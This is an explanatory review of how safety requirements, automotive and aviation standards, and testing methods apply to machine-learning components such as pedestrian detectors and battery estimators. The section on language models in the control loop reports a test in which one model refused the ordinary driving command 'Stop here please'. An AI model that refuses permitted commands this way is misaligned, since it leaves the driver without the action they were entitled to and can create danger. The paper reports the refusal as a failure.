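# Machine learning in safety-critical systems: how testing, specification and robustness methods relate to safety requirements

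## How safety requirements are set and why machine learning disrupts the method

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, train brakes, radiotherapy machines and reactor shutdown systems. To make such systems acceptably safe, engineers work out what could go wrong, decide how rarely it may happen, write requirements for every part and check each part against them. They developed this method over several decades, and its record is good. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

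Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices want it because it is by far the most successful way to make a computer recognise objects in camera images. Engineers can test a learned component (a part of a system trained on data) together with the processing just before and after it, and they can measure how it copes with disturbed inputs. However, they mostly cannot tell from those results how many people the system will hurt.

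In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, a camera films the road, a neural network marks the pedestrians in each image, and a controller calculates whether the car is about to hit one of them and, if so, applies the brakes.

### From hazard to test

Engineers start by identifying hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. This car has at least two: failing to brake for a pedestrian in its path, and braking hard when its path is clear, which can cause the car behind to hit it. A more sensitive detector tends to miss fewer pedestrians but cause more needless braking, so engineers must consider both hazards together.

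The next step is risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how severe the harm from each hazard would be and how often it would occur, and combine the two into a risk. It must then be decided how much risk is tolerable. The National Academies treat this as a social question for engineers, companies, regulators and the public, whose answer varies with context. The same aircraft, for example, has a different tolerable risk in military and in commercial use. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, even though some risk remains.

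The assessment leads to a safety requirement, which states what the system must do, or how rarely it may fail, for the risk to be acceptable. The car might be required to stop in time for any pedestrian crossing its path, failing no more than once in a stated number of hours. The assessment also leads to an integrity level, which specifies how much rigour is required. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the car and aircraft industries have their own scales. Higher levels typically require more redundancy, stricter design rules and more testing.

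A requirement of this kind applies within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The braking car's ODD might be public roads at up to 60 km/h, by day or under street lighting, without snow. Narrowing the ODD is often the easiest safety measure. A maker that cannot show that the car works safely in fog can exclude fog from the ODD, but the car must then detect fog and respond to it safely.

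Engineers then divide the requirement among the parts, often using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The example car has a single chain from camera to brakes, so if any part fails, the whole system fails, and the small failure probabilities of the parts roughly add up. If the car may fail once in a million hours, the combined failure rate of the camera, detector, controller and brakes must stay within that limit. Adding a radar that can also spot pedestrians allows the camera a higher failure rate, because both sensors would have to fail on the same occasion.

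Design, code and tests follow, and each refers back to a requirement. Suppose the controller must command full braking whenever the predicted time to a collision falls below 1.2 seconds. A programmer writes that comparison, and a tester tries it at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 seconds. A reviewer checks that every requirement has code and a test, and that all the code serves some requirement. The usual guidelines for safety software also require removing code that the program can never reach (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*). This method works because the requirement specifies the correct output for every input, so a failed test can be traced to a line of code and a passed test is evidence that the code meets a written requirement.

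Verification checks that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are right for the intended use. The controller could pass verification by meeting the 1.2-second requirement in every test, yet fail validation because 1.2 seconds is too late to keep the car from hitting people on wet roads.

Finally, the maker assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. It links each hazard to the measures against it and each measure to test results or analyses. After release, the maker keeps monitoring the system because wear, updates and changing roads can undermine the argument.

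### Random and systematic failures

The method treats random hardware failures differently from design mistakes. Random hardware failures come from wear and breakage, such as a solder joint cracking inside the camera. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, which defines them as occurring unpredictably during the life of a part and says they "follow a probability distribution". An engineer can count cracked joints across thousands of cameras, work out a rate per hour and enter it in the fault tree.

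A systematic failure has a definite cause in design or development, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures will remove it. If the programmer typed 0.12 instead of 1.2, every car in the fleet has the fault and brakes too late. Software does not wear out, so the standards treat its faults as systematic and set no failure rates for it. Setting a rate would also be impractical, because developers fix the bugs they know about and cannot count the rest.

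For software, the standards instead require a rigorous development process: reviews, coding rules and independent testing, with more of each when failure would have worse consequences. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how this works in civil aviation. Numerical safety objectives apply only to hardware, and the guidance on software deliberately avoids failure probabilities. Both schemes depend on the severity of the consequences, because a worse outcome brings both a lower permitted failure rate for the hardware and a stricter process for the software. A failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, is permitted about once in a thousand flight hours.

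### How a network learns

A neural network is a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the braking car, the network takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a box around each pedestrian. To train it, developers collect images and pay people to draw the correct boxes, called labels. A training algorithm runs the network on these images and computes a loss function, a score that rises when the network misses pedestrians, draws boxes where there are none, or puts boxes in the wrong place. The algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the score and repeats the process many times, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

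A network can do well on its training images by learning their peculiarities, so developers keep some labelled images out of training. If the network gets $k$ of $m$ held-out images wrong, its estimated error rate on new images is $k/m$. Mohseni and colleagues point out that this estimate assumes the training images, the held-out images and the images encountered in use all come from the same distribution, which here means the same mix of streets, weather and people.

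Nobody expects the rate to be zero. According to the National Academies, training rarely finds parameters that fit even the training images perfectly, and a perfect fit would not guarantee correct results on new images. Errors also arise because some labels are wrong and some objects are hard to make out, such as a distant pedestrian in rain who may be only a few grey pixels. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours common cases over rare ones. A network may also rely on a coincidence in the data. One system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

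### Why a learned component fits neither category

Once training ends and the parameters are fixed, the network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same boxes. If the car misses a pedestrian in an image, every other car with the same network would miss that pedestrian in that image too. The cause lies in the network's development rather than in a broken part, so by the usual definitions this is a systematic failure.

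But the images arrive in a mix that no developer controls, and that is enough to give the network a failure probability. Pai writes it as

$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and $y$ is the correct output. The term $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is the probability that the input occurs in use. The network is wrong on a fixed but unknown set of inputs, so the only randomness is in which inputs occur.

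Neither of the usual controls works well on a trained network. A rigorous development process is meant to find and remove faults, but a network has no line of code to correct, and retraining it on one missed pedestrian can change its answers elsewhere. The National Academies say that the established techniques against systematic failures are generally incompatible with ML because ML is not driven by a specification. The usual protection against random failures is a spare, but a second copy of the same network makes the same error on the same image. The failure rate also depends on where the system is used. If a car moves from a dry, sunny city to one with dark, wet winters, the input distribution $\Pr_X$ changes, and so does the failure rate, even though the network's parameters stay the same.

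Authors disagree about how to classify ML errors. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) counts them as systematic because a biased dataset, like a software bug, is a development mistake, though the survey adds that IEC 61508 is not explicit about ML. The white paper on certified systems holds that ML modelling is stochastic and therefore has random errors as well, which seems truer of the training process than of the frozen network it produces. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving an AI system part of the budget for random failures, since its behaviour can be predicted only statistically. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) classifies the errors as systematic but still sets a numerical target, because some faults will probably remain and techniques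 exist for estimating how often use will trigger them.

Keeping the label and adding a number seems the most defensible choice. It keeps developers responsible for the causes of errors and provides the figure required for the fault tree. Pai does much the same by entering insufficient model performance in a fault tree, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice. However, the number is only as reliable as the knowledge of $\Pr_X$ used to calculate it, which is limited for public roads.

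### What the tests measure and what the requirement limits

Tests and analyses of learned components yield accuracy figures (the share of held-out images a network gets right), coverage scores (the share of a list of situations or network states that the tests exercised) and robustness bounds (how far an input can change, in a stated way, before the output may change). Safety requirements limit the rate of harm in use, such as collisions with pedestrians per hour of driving, and no accepted rule converts any of these results into such a rate.

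Networks with the same per-image accuracy can lead to very different collision rates. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 3% of images, and the car hits someone only if the network misses that person in ten consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is $0.03^{10}$, less than one in a thousand trillion. If the misses all fall on the same people, say those in dark coats at dusk, the car fails in 3 of every 100 encounters. To estimate the collision rate from the accuracy figure, an engineer would need to know how errors cluster in time, how often each kind of scene occurs, which errors matter (missing a person 15 metres ahead is more dangerous than missing one 200 metres away), and what the driver and the rest of the car do during the misses.

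Published safety arguments tend not to show how a component's performance affects the safety of the whole system. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) examined earlier safety case templates and found little connecting vehicle-level requirements to component-level claims. One template includes the sample claims that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. Both figures are illustrative, but the template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. Salay and colleagues propose an argument that would connect the two levels.

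Later work suggests that the problem remained open. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) still ranks the systematic specification of ML safety requirements among the most significant challenges. An ML safety requirement restates a safety requirement in terms that a learned component can be built and tested against. Pai (2025) writes that the relation between system objectives and model metrics is often unclear, and offers an initial method for one aircraft example. The method treats successive camera images as independent. Pai concedes that they are not, and therefore uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify that a finished component meets them.

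### The National Academies' diagnosis

The National Academies concluded that integrating ML safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline" drawing on both ML and systems engineering. This is an expert committee's judgement, based on what was known at the end of 2024, and it covers only physical harm. The committee's main reason is that ML researchers and safety engineers, who have different habits, now have to build the same product. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, explains that ML researchers look mostly at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, above all where a person could be hit. The committee's chair, George Pappas, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, whereas ML researchers want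 a model that works everywhere.

The committee's best-known comparison sets 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, against an error rate of $10^{-9}$ expected of safety-critical systems. The committee concludes that existing ML methods alone cannot bridge the difference, but it gives no unit for the $10^{-9}$. ImageNet errors are counted per image, while safety targets are usually set per hour or per demand, and a camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. The 97.0% also comes from a 2019 paper. The comparison therefore does not measure the size of the gap. The committee's practical conclusion, that the rest of the system must be able to tolerate a fallible component, does not depend on the comparison.

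For development, the committee favours dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and collecting enough data to reach a set accuracy in each, with higher accuracy required where the harm would be worse. Setting a figure for each scenario would prevent good results on empty motorways from offsetting bad ones at crossings. A separate team would gather its own data for verification. The committee says designers choose the accuracy figures by trading off the cost of data, the resulting error rate and the expense of handling errors elsewhere in the system, but it gives no procedure for deriving the figure for a crossing from the tolerable risk to the person on it.

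## What the road vehicle standards ask of machine learning

Four safety standards are relevant to car makers that use machine learning. Three are from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but performs too poorly, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers hazards from artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles. The fourth, ANSI/UL 4600, is a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. The standards specify which analyses to carry out and which evidence to keep, but none of them sets a limit on how often a pedestrian detector may miss someone.

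### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (possibly fatal injuries). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is the probability of being in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it is for the driver or others to avert the harm. A table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D.

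*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower sum gives QM, for quality management, which means the standard sets no special safety requirements. For example, if a team rated failing to brake for a pedestrian S3, E3 and C2, the sum would be 8 and the hazard would get ASIL B.

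Every safety requirement derived from a hazard, including those on software, inherits the hazard's ASIL. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage, and the ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each one. The standard sets no failure rates for software, so the maker's evidence is a record of reviews, analyses and tests that traces the software back to the hazards.

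In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) reviewed the 75 software techniques in the standard's first edition to see how far a trained network could satisfy them. Of these techniques, 34 concern individual software units, the level at which a network replaces handwritten code. They found that about 40% of the 34 did not apply to a learned component.

Salay and Czarnecki then examined two obstacles separately. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can read a network's parameters the way a reviewer reads code. For each obstacle they marked every verification and testing method as usable or not, and calculated the usable share at each ASIL $a$ as

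$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

Here $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ stays usable and 0 otherwise, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The shares below are averages over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
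| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems at once, a case that Salay and Czarnecki did not score. A method must work despite both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. These shares reflect Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of what is usable, and they weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, which may not match how many faults they find. The shares still help explain why engineers rely so heavily on test results for learned components, since they can no longer use most of the ways of inspecting the component directly.

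Salay and Czarnecki also argue that the training images cannot replace a specification. A specification covers every input of some class, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set is a finite list of examples that may not be representative.

### ISO 21448 and insufficient performance

A car's automatic braking system can miss a person in a dark coat at dusk even when the camera works and the software runs as built. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It calls the weakness in the system (here, poor detection at low contrast) a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it (the dark coat at dusk) a triggering condition.

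The team must shrink the sets of known and unknown unsafe situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) note that an early version of the standard treated a machine learning model as a black box and suggested improving the model's performance and robustness, which they say is very hard.

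ISO 21448 also covers some hazards that ISO 26262 leaves to ordinary quality management (QM). Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the car mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, it may offer hands-off driving where the feature cannot operate safely. They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and therefore QM under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rarely the situation arises.

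That assessment needs an acceptance criterion, and the standard offers several principles for choosing one. One requires the new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, and another requires its benefits to outweigh any risks it adds. A third requires the maker to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a fourth compares the added risk with people's existing risk of death. The team then breaks the criterion down into validation targets, which are measurable goals for testing each class of scenario in simulation, on test tracks or on public roads.

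Of the three ISO documents, this one comes closest to limiting the rate of harm. However, it supplies principles rather than numbers, so two manufacturers could follow different principles and set different targets. The targets also apply to the vehicle's behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki observed that, unlike ISO 26262, the draft set no requirements on software development.

### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle, step by step

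In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document it can issue faster than a full standard. It covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and addresses risks from three sources, which ISO lists as systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies" of AI elements. The third category covers a network's wrong answers separately, so a manufacturer doesn't first have to decide whether they are systematic or random errors.

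ISO/PAS 8800 complements the two older standards. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that it governs an AI system as a whole and the trained models inside it, while ISO 26262 still governs any ordinary code in the system. In the braking car, the code that resizes camera images would stay under ISO 26262 even though it feeds the network.

**Allocating safety requirements.** The lifecycle begins once the vehicle-level analysis is complete. Engineers assign the AI system its share of the vehicle's safety requirements, such as detecting a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the document takes the vehicle-level requirements as given and demands traceability from them to the AI system "without providing specific methodical guidance". At this step,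 developers would have to turn the braking car's permitted failure rate into a permitted miss rate for the network, but they get neither a method nor a criterion for doing so.

**Defining the input space.** Developers describe the inputs that the AI system must handle, starting from the operational design domain. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. If the description of the environment leaves out areas hidden from view, the training data may leave them out too. Finding this omission leads to a concrete requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. Neither Nolte and colleagues nor Abbaspour and colleagues report a criterion for when the description is complete. Such a criterion may not be possible for public roads, since no team can foresee every situation on them.

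The ISO document lists AI safety properties to choose from. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives the model-related ones as robustness, generalisation capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. ISO describes the properties as material for an assurance claim, and adds that the document does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

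**Deriving AI safety requirements.** Developers derive these requirements from the allocated requirements, the input space, the chosen properties, safety analyses and any weaknesses found in operation. This is the closest the lifecycle comes to a method, but it doesn't explain how to set the numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate it, using their own figures, with a component that judges whether the car is inside the area where it may drive hands-off. For robustness, accuracy must drop by less than 1% when the GPS position is off by 5 metres. For reliability, at least 99% of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Because the car could leave the area unnoticed, they also require a confidence score, computed at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must start alerting the driver and slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

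These figures do not fit together well. If each score counts as one classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them. An accuracy of 99% would then allow 1,800 errors, but the same requirement allows only one. The paper also suggests a vehicle-level target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, a thousand times that rate. The car might still meet the target, because many false classifications would do no harm, but the paper does not estimate how many would be harmless. It proposes measuring the risk in tests and tightening the requirements until the result is good enough.

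**Managing data and analysing errors.** Datasets have their own lifecycle, from data requirements through design and verification to maintenance, and developers must link every AI safety requirement to the dataset requirements that serve it. This process does not specify how many images of, for example, pedestrians at dusk are enough. Developers can choose among established techniques to find the causes of AI errors. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend several, including fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, which works out the consequences of each way a part can fail.

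Developers verify the AI system on its own against the AI safety requirements, then validate it as part of the larger system. Skoglund and colleagues list suitable tests that developers can choose from, including statistical tests with a stated confidence interval, tests with disturbed inputs, cases designed by experts, and searches that use the model's gradients (how its output responds to small input changes) to find likely failures. Developers set the pass mark earlier, when they write the requirements, so if they derive the requirements poorly, the tests will be weak too.

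**Monitoring in use.** After release, the maker must watch for new risks, have a response ready for unacceptable ones and approve any modified AI system again before it returns to the road. These are process requirements. A maker that retrains the braking car's network on missed pedestrians must repeat the approval, but it must decide for itself how many misses in the field make the risk unacceptable.

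The main change since Salay and his co-authors' study is that developers no longer have to adapt rules for handwritten code to a trained network. The standards now set separate requirements for data, performance and behaviour in use. A network still lacks a complete specification and readable logic, which no standard could provide.

### Whether a learned component can reach an ASIL

CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) claims that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how AI systems should achieve an ASIL. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, makes this claim while presenting its own remedy. Iyenghar's *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (2025) makes a similar claim about ISO 26262, but it draws on a paper she wrote with the same CARIAD staff, so it is not independent support.

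The claim nevertheless appears to be right. Abbaspour and colleagues and Skoglund and colleagues both cover the document's lifecycle in detail, but neither describes a table that matches methods to ASILs, as ISO 26262 does for ordinary software. Nolte and colleagues, who have no stake in CARIAD's scheme, find a related lack of guidance on connecting vehicle-level requirements to the AI system. A pedestrian detector can therefore inherit ASIL B from its hazard even though its maker has no agreed list of what ASIL B requires for a neural network.

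CARIAD proposes adding three phases to the lifecycle, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase must achieve stated properties, such as robustness, and each test method gets a rigour value, an idea taken from IEC 61508. More effective methods get a higher ASIL. CARIAD reports that teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme, and one team says it revealed gaps in its choice of training data.

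Such a scheme would give assessors something to check and would restore the logic of ISO 26262, which uses rigour as a substitute for a measured failure rate. Long experience with ordinary software supports this substitution. For networks, someone would still have to show that components tested with the more rigorous methods fail less often on the road, and CARIAD offers no such data.

A new edition may address the matter, but the evidence for a revision is thin. The Serbian standards institute's copy of ISO's record lists ISO/PAS 8800 at stage 90.92 since 10 February 2026, which means it is to be revised. The Albanian institute's copy still lists it only as published.

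### A battery estimator as a test case

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a component much simpler than a pedestrian detector. It estimates an electric car battery's state of charge, the percentage of capacity that remains. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. Skoglund and colleagues focus mostly on underestimates, which they link to the worst hazard, a battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment.

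Their design pairs the network with a simple non-AI monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's output to prevent thermal runaway. ISO 26262 applies to the monitor, which engineers can develop to a high integrity level by the usual methods. The monitor does not cover every way the network can fail, so the network must still meet some safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. The paper groups these into three concerns: detecting abnormal behaviour during operation, checking the network's output against expected behaviour with test patterns, and responding properly to sensor readings outside the valid range.

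The experiment addresses the second concern. It used an existing recurrent network, a type suited to measurements over time, that predicts the charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. Each reading is a 64-bit number scaled to between zero and one. Each test fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the predictions with those from undisturbed data. The tests covered bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs.

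Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. The size of a disturbance did not reliably predict its effect. Fixing temperature bits at 0 distorted the input data more than the same fault did for voltage or current, but changed the predictions least. A fault's effect also depended on when it occurred. Fixing bit 11 of the voltage at 1 had a significant effect only once the charge had fallen below about 44%, because that bit is already 1 at higher voltages.

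Because of how computers store such numbers, some faults are probably easier to catch than others. Fixing bit 11 at 1 turns a scaled voltage of 0.4 into 1.6, which a simple range check would reject. Fixing one of the leading bits at 0 pushes the value close to zero, which is still within range, so the car would need to compare it with readings from other sensors.

The results are limited evidence for a safety requirement. The authors set no limit on how large an error may be, so no run could pass or fail. They compared the network's disturbed predictions with its undisturbed ones instead of the true charge, and they left the evaluation of the monitor to future work. The training data covered six discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while the battery charges. The authors consider the results illustrative for charging as well. The case study shows that the two documents can be used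 together on a real component, with each covering part of the work. It does not establish how large an error the battery can tolerate, though this ought to be far easier to settle than for a camera on a public road.

### Language models in the control loop

The lifecycle assumes that the developer chooses the data and can trace requirements into it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, appraises proposals to let large language models turn a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. The assumption fails here because a car maker typically buys such a model from an AI company and has little control over, or knowledge of, how that company trained it.

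Researchers ran Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and executes the driving script that the model selects. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action, with a maximum of 4.6 seconds. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 25 metres in 1.8 seconds, so even the fastest average is too slow for anything urgent. In one run, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please".

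Between 57% and 70% of the models' choices matched a simple keyword rule, but this does not measure accuracy, because the rule itself answered "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left. The test used so few commands that the authors claim only to show that such failures can occur. The delays were measured for particular models on one set-up and will soon be out of date.

Feakins and colleagues' finding about the standards should last longer. ISO 21448 treats the delay as a performance limitation, while ISO/PAS 8800 treats the refusal as a failure of value alignment. Value alignment means that the system's behaviour matches human values and the intended use. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the topic a few short sections and suggests measures such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework, written value specifications and reward modelling. Usually only the company that trains the model can do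 reward modelling, and nobody has yet shown that written instructions are dependable enough for safety-critical use. Feakins and colleagues had to mark parts of their safety argument for delayed steering as incomplete under both standards.

### Who should set the threshold

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ANSI/UL 4600 lists problems specific to neural networks, including adversarial inputs (ones altered deliberately to cause errors), and requires a rigorous justification of every safety claim. The maker therefore has to argue that the system is safe and defend the thresholds used in that argument.

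There is a reasonable case for leaving thresholds to manufacturers. ISO/PAS 8800 has to cover battery estimators as well as pedestrian detectors, and even two pedestrian detectors may need different miss rates if one works alone and the other works with a radar. A network could also meet a fixed accuracy figure even if its few misses all involved the same group of people. The manufacturer knows the rest of the car and its operating conditions, and can set a figure that suits them.

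The danger is that a maker will set the threshold at the level its product already achieves. Skoglund and colleagues note that the safety requirements may need adjusting when the AI system cannot meet them, for instance because suitable data are hard to find. Excluding night driving in response would make the car safer, but permitting more misses would not. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that independent assessors draw on evidence from different test environments, as in the United Nations' New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving of 2021. This would help assessors check a maker's measurements, but it would not prevent the maker from setting a lax threshold.

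The case for letting manufacturers set their own targets is much stronger for components than for the whole vehicle. How many objects a detector may miss depends on the car's design, but the tolerable risk to a person on a crossing is the same whoever built the car. A regulator could set the tolerable risk and let the manufacturer set the limit on misses, provided the manufacturer shows how it derived that limit from the risk.

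## What aviation certification asks of machine learning

An aviation authority must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. For software, that approval depends on tracing code to requirements, and a trained network has no code that can be traced this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore keep machine learning out of the most critical functions for now, while they and the industry work out what evidence could replace the tracing.

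### How tracing works and where it stops

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or malfunctioned. The worst effect determines the function's design assurance level (DAL). The levels run from DAL A, where a failure could be catastrophic, which normally means losing the aircraft, to DAL E, where a failure has no effect on safety. DAL C is for "major" effects, such as a large increase in the crew's workload.

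The guidelines for airborne software, DO-178C, set objectives for each level. Developers break the system's requirements down into detailed ones, write code from those, and record the links in both directions. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests reach. If no test reaches a statement in the code, either a test or a requirement is missing or the code serves no purpose, and the developers have to determine which. This process gives the authority good grounds to believe that the software does what the requirements state and nothing else.

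Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, describe how this breaks down for a neural network in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network gets its behaviour from data, so there are no detailed requirements to write code from, and nobody can link an individual parameter to a requirement. Measuring which parts of the network the tests reached is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100% coverage. Developers train the network on powerful computers, and converting it to run on small ones in the aircraft can change its behaviour slightly.

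Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on machine learning in aviation in 2019. Its first publication was a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021; SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The committee reviewed the current standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assessed whether they were compatible with machine learning, and outlined what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods alone do not give adequate confidence.

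SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the committee for the FAA, describes much the same obstacles. The older standards still apply to everything around the network, and the committee is writing a new standard for the network itself.

### The machine learning constituent

The new standard (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324) applies to a "machine learning constituent", which SAE International & EUROCAE define as a bounded set of one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Developers and authorities treat the constituent as a single entity. It may contain several complete software and hardware items or be only part of one.

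In a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, the constituent would include the network and the code that scales each image for it. System engineers would write requirements for the whole package by conventional methods, and the new process would begin inside it. The car standards draw the boundary differently, leaving the scaling code under ISO 26262. The aviation boundary helps testing because a badly scaled image can make the network miss an aircraft, just as poor training can, and tests of the whole package would catch both.

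The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and only models that stay fixed after installation. The highest level it covers is DAL C, so a developer cannot use it for a function that the hazard assessment assigns DAL A or B. For the functions it covers, the objectives and the evidence depend on how serious a failure would be. The committee has left human factors and information security out of the first issue, and plans to cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in a second.

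The DAL C limit probably protects people more than any single objective does. Nobody yet knows how well the new kinds of evidence predict behaviour in flight, and the limit keeps the consequences tolerable if they predict it poorly. It also rules out many of the uses manufacturers most want machine learning for, such as landing an aircraft by camera without a pilot watching.

### Who sets the thresholds

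The August 2025 presentation describes the draft as performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under this approach, a constituent is acceptable if its measured performance reaches the set thresholds and its remaining errors are tolerable. This differs greatly from DO-178C, which sets no permitted error rate for software.

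Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because misses can cluster here as they can with the braking car. A traffic-warning network that detects 98% of aircraft in the test images could still miss every white glider against cloud. Better thresholds would help, such as separate ones for each type of aircraft and background, or one based on whole encounters instead of images, but choosing them would then be most of the safety work.

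According to the same presentation, a deployed model is ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation allows for open problem reports, which record known defects that remain when the authority approves the software. Handwritten code is "correct" if it meets its requirements in every case. A network that misses some aircraft in its own test set can be correct only in the sense that it reached its threshold, so a lenient threshold would let a poor network count as correct.

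SAE International & EUROCAE say that system-level requirements guide performance, data quality and the process. So in practice, the company applying for approval would propose the thresholds, and the authority would accept or reject them.

Aviation is better placed than the car industry to do this well, because its authorities already state how often a failure of each severity may happen. For failures with major effects, the usual limit is about one in 100,000 flight hours. Under the division of labour suggested above for cars, the regulator sets the tolerable risk and the manufacturer derives a limit on misses from it. That second step is missing in aviation too.

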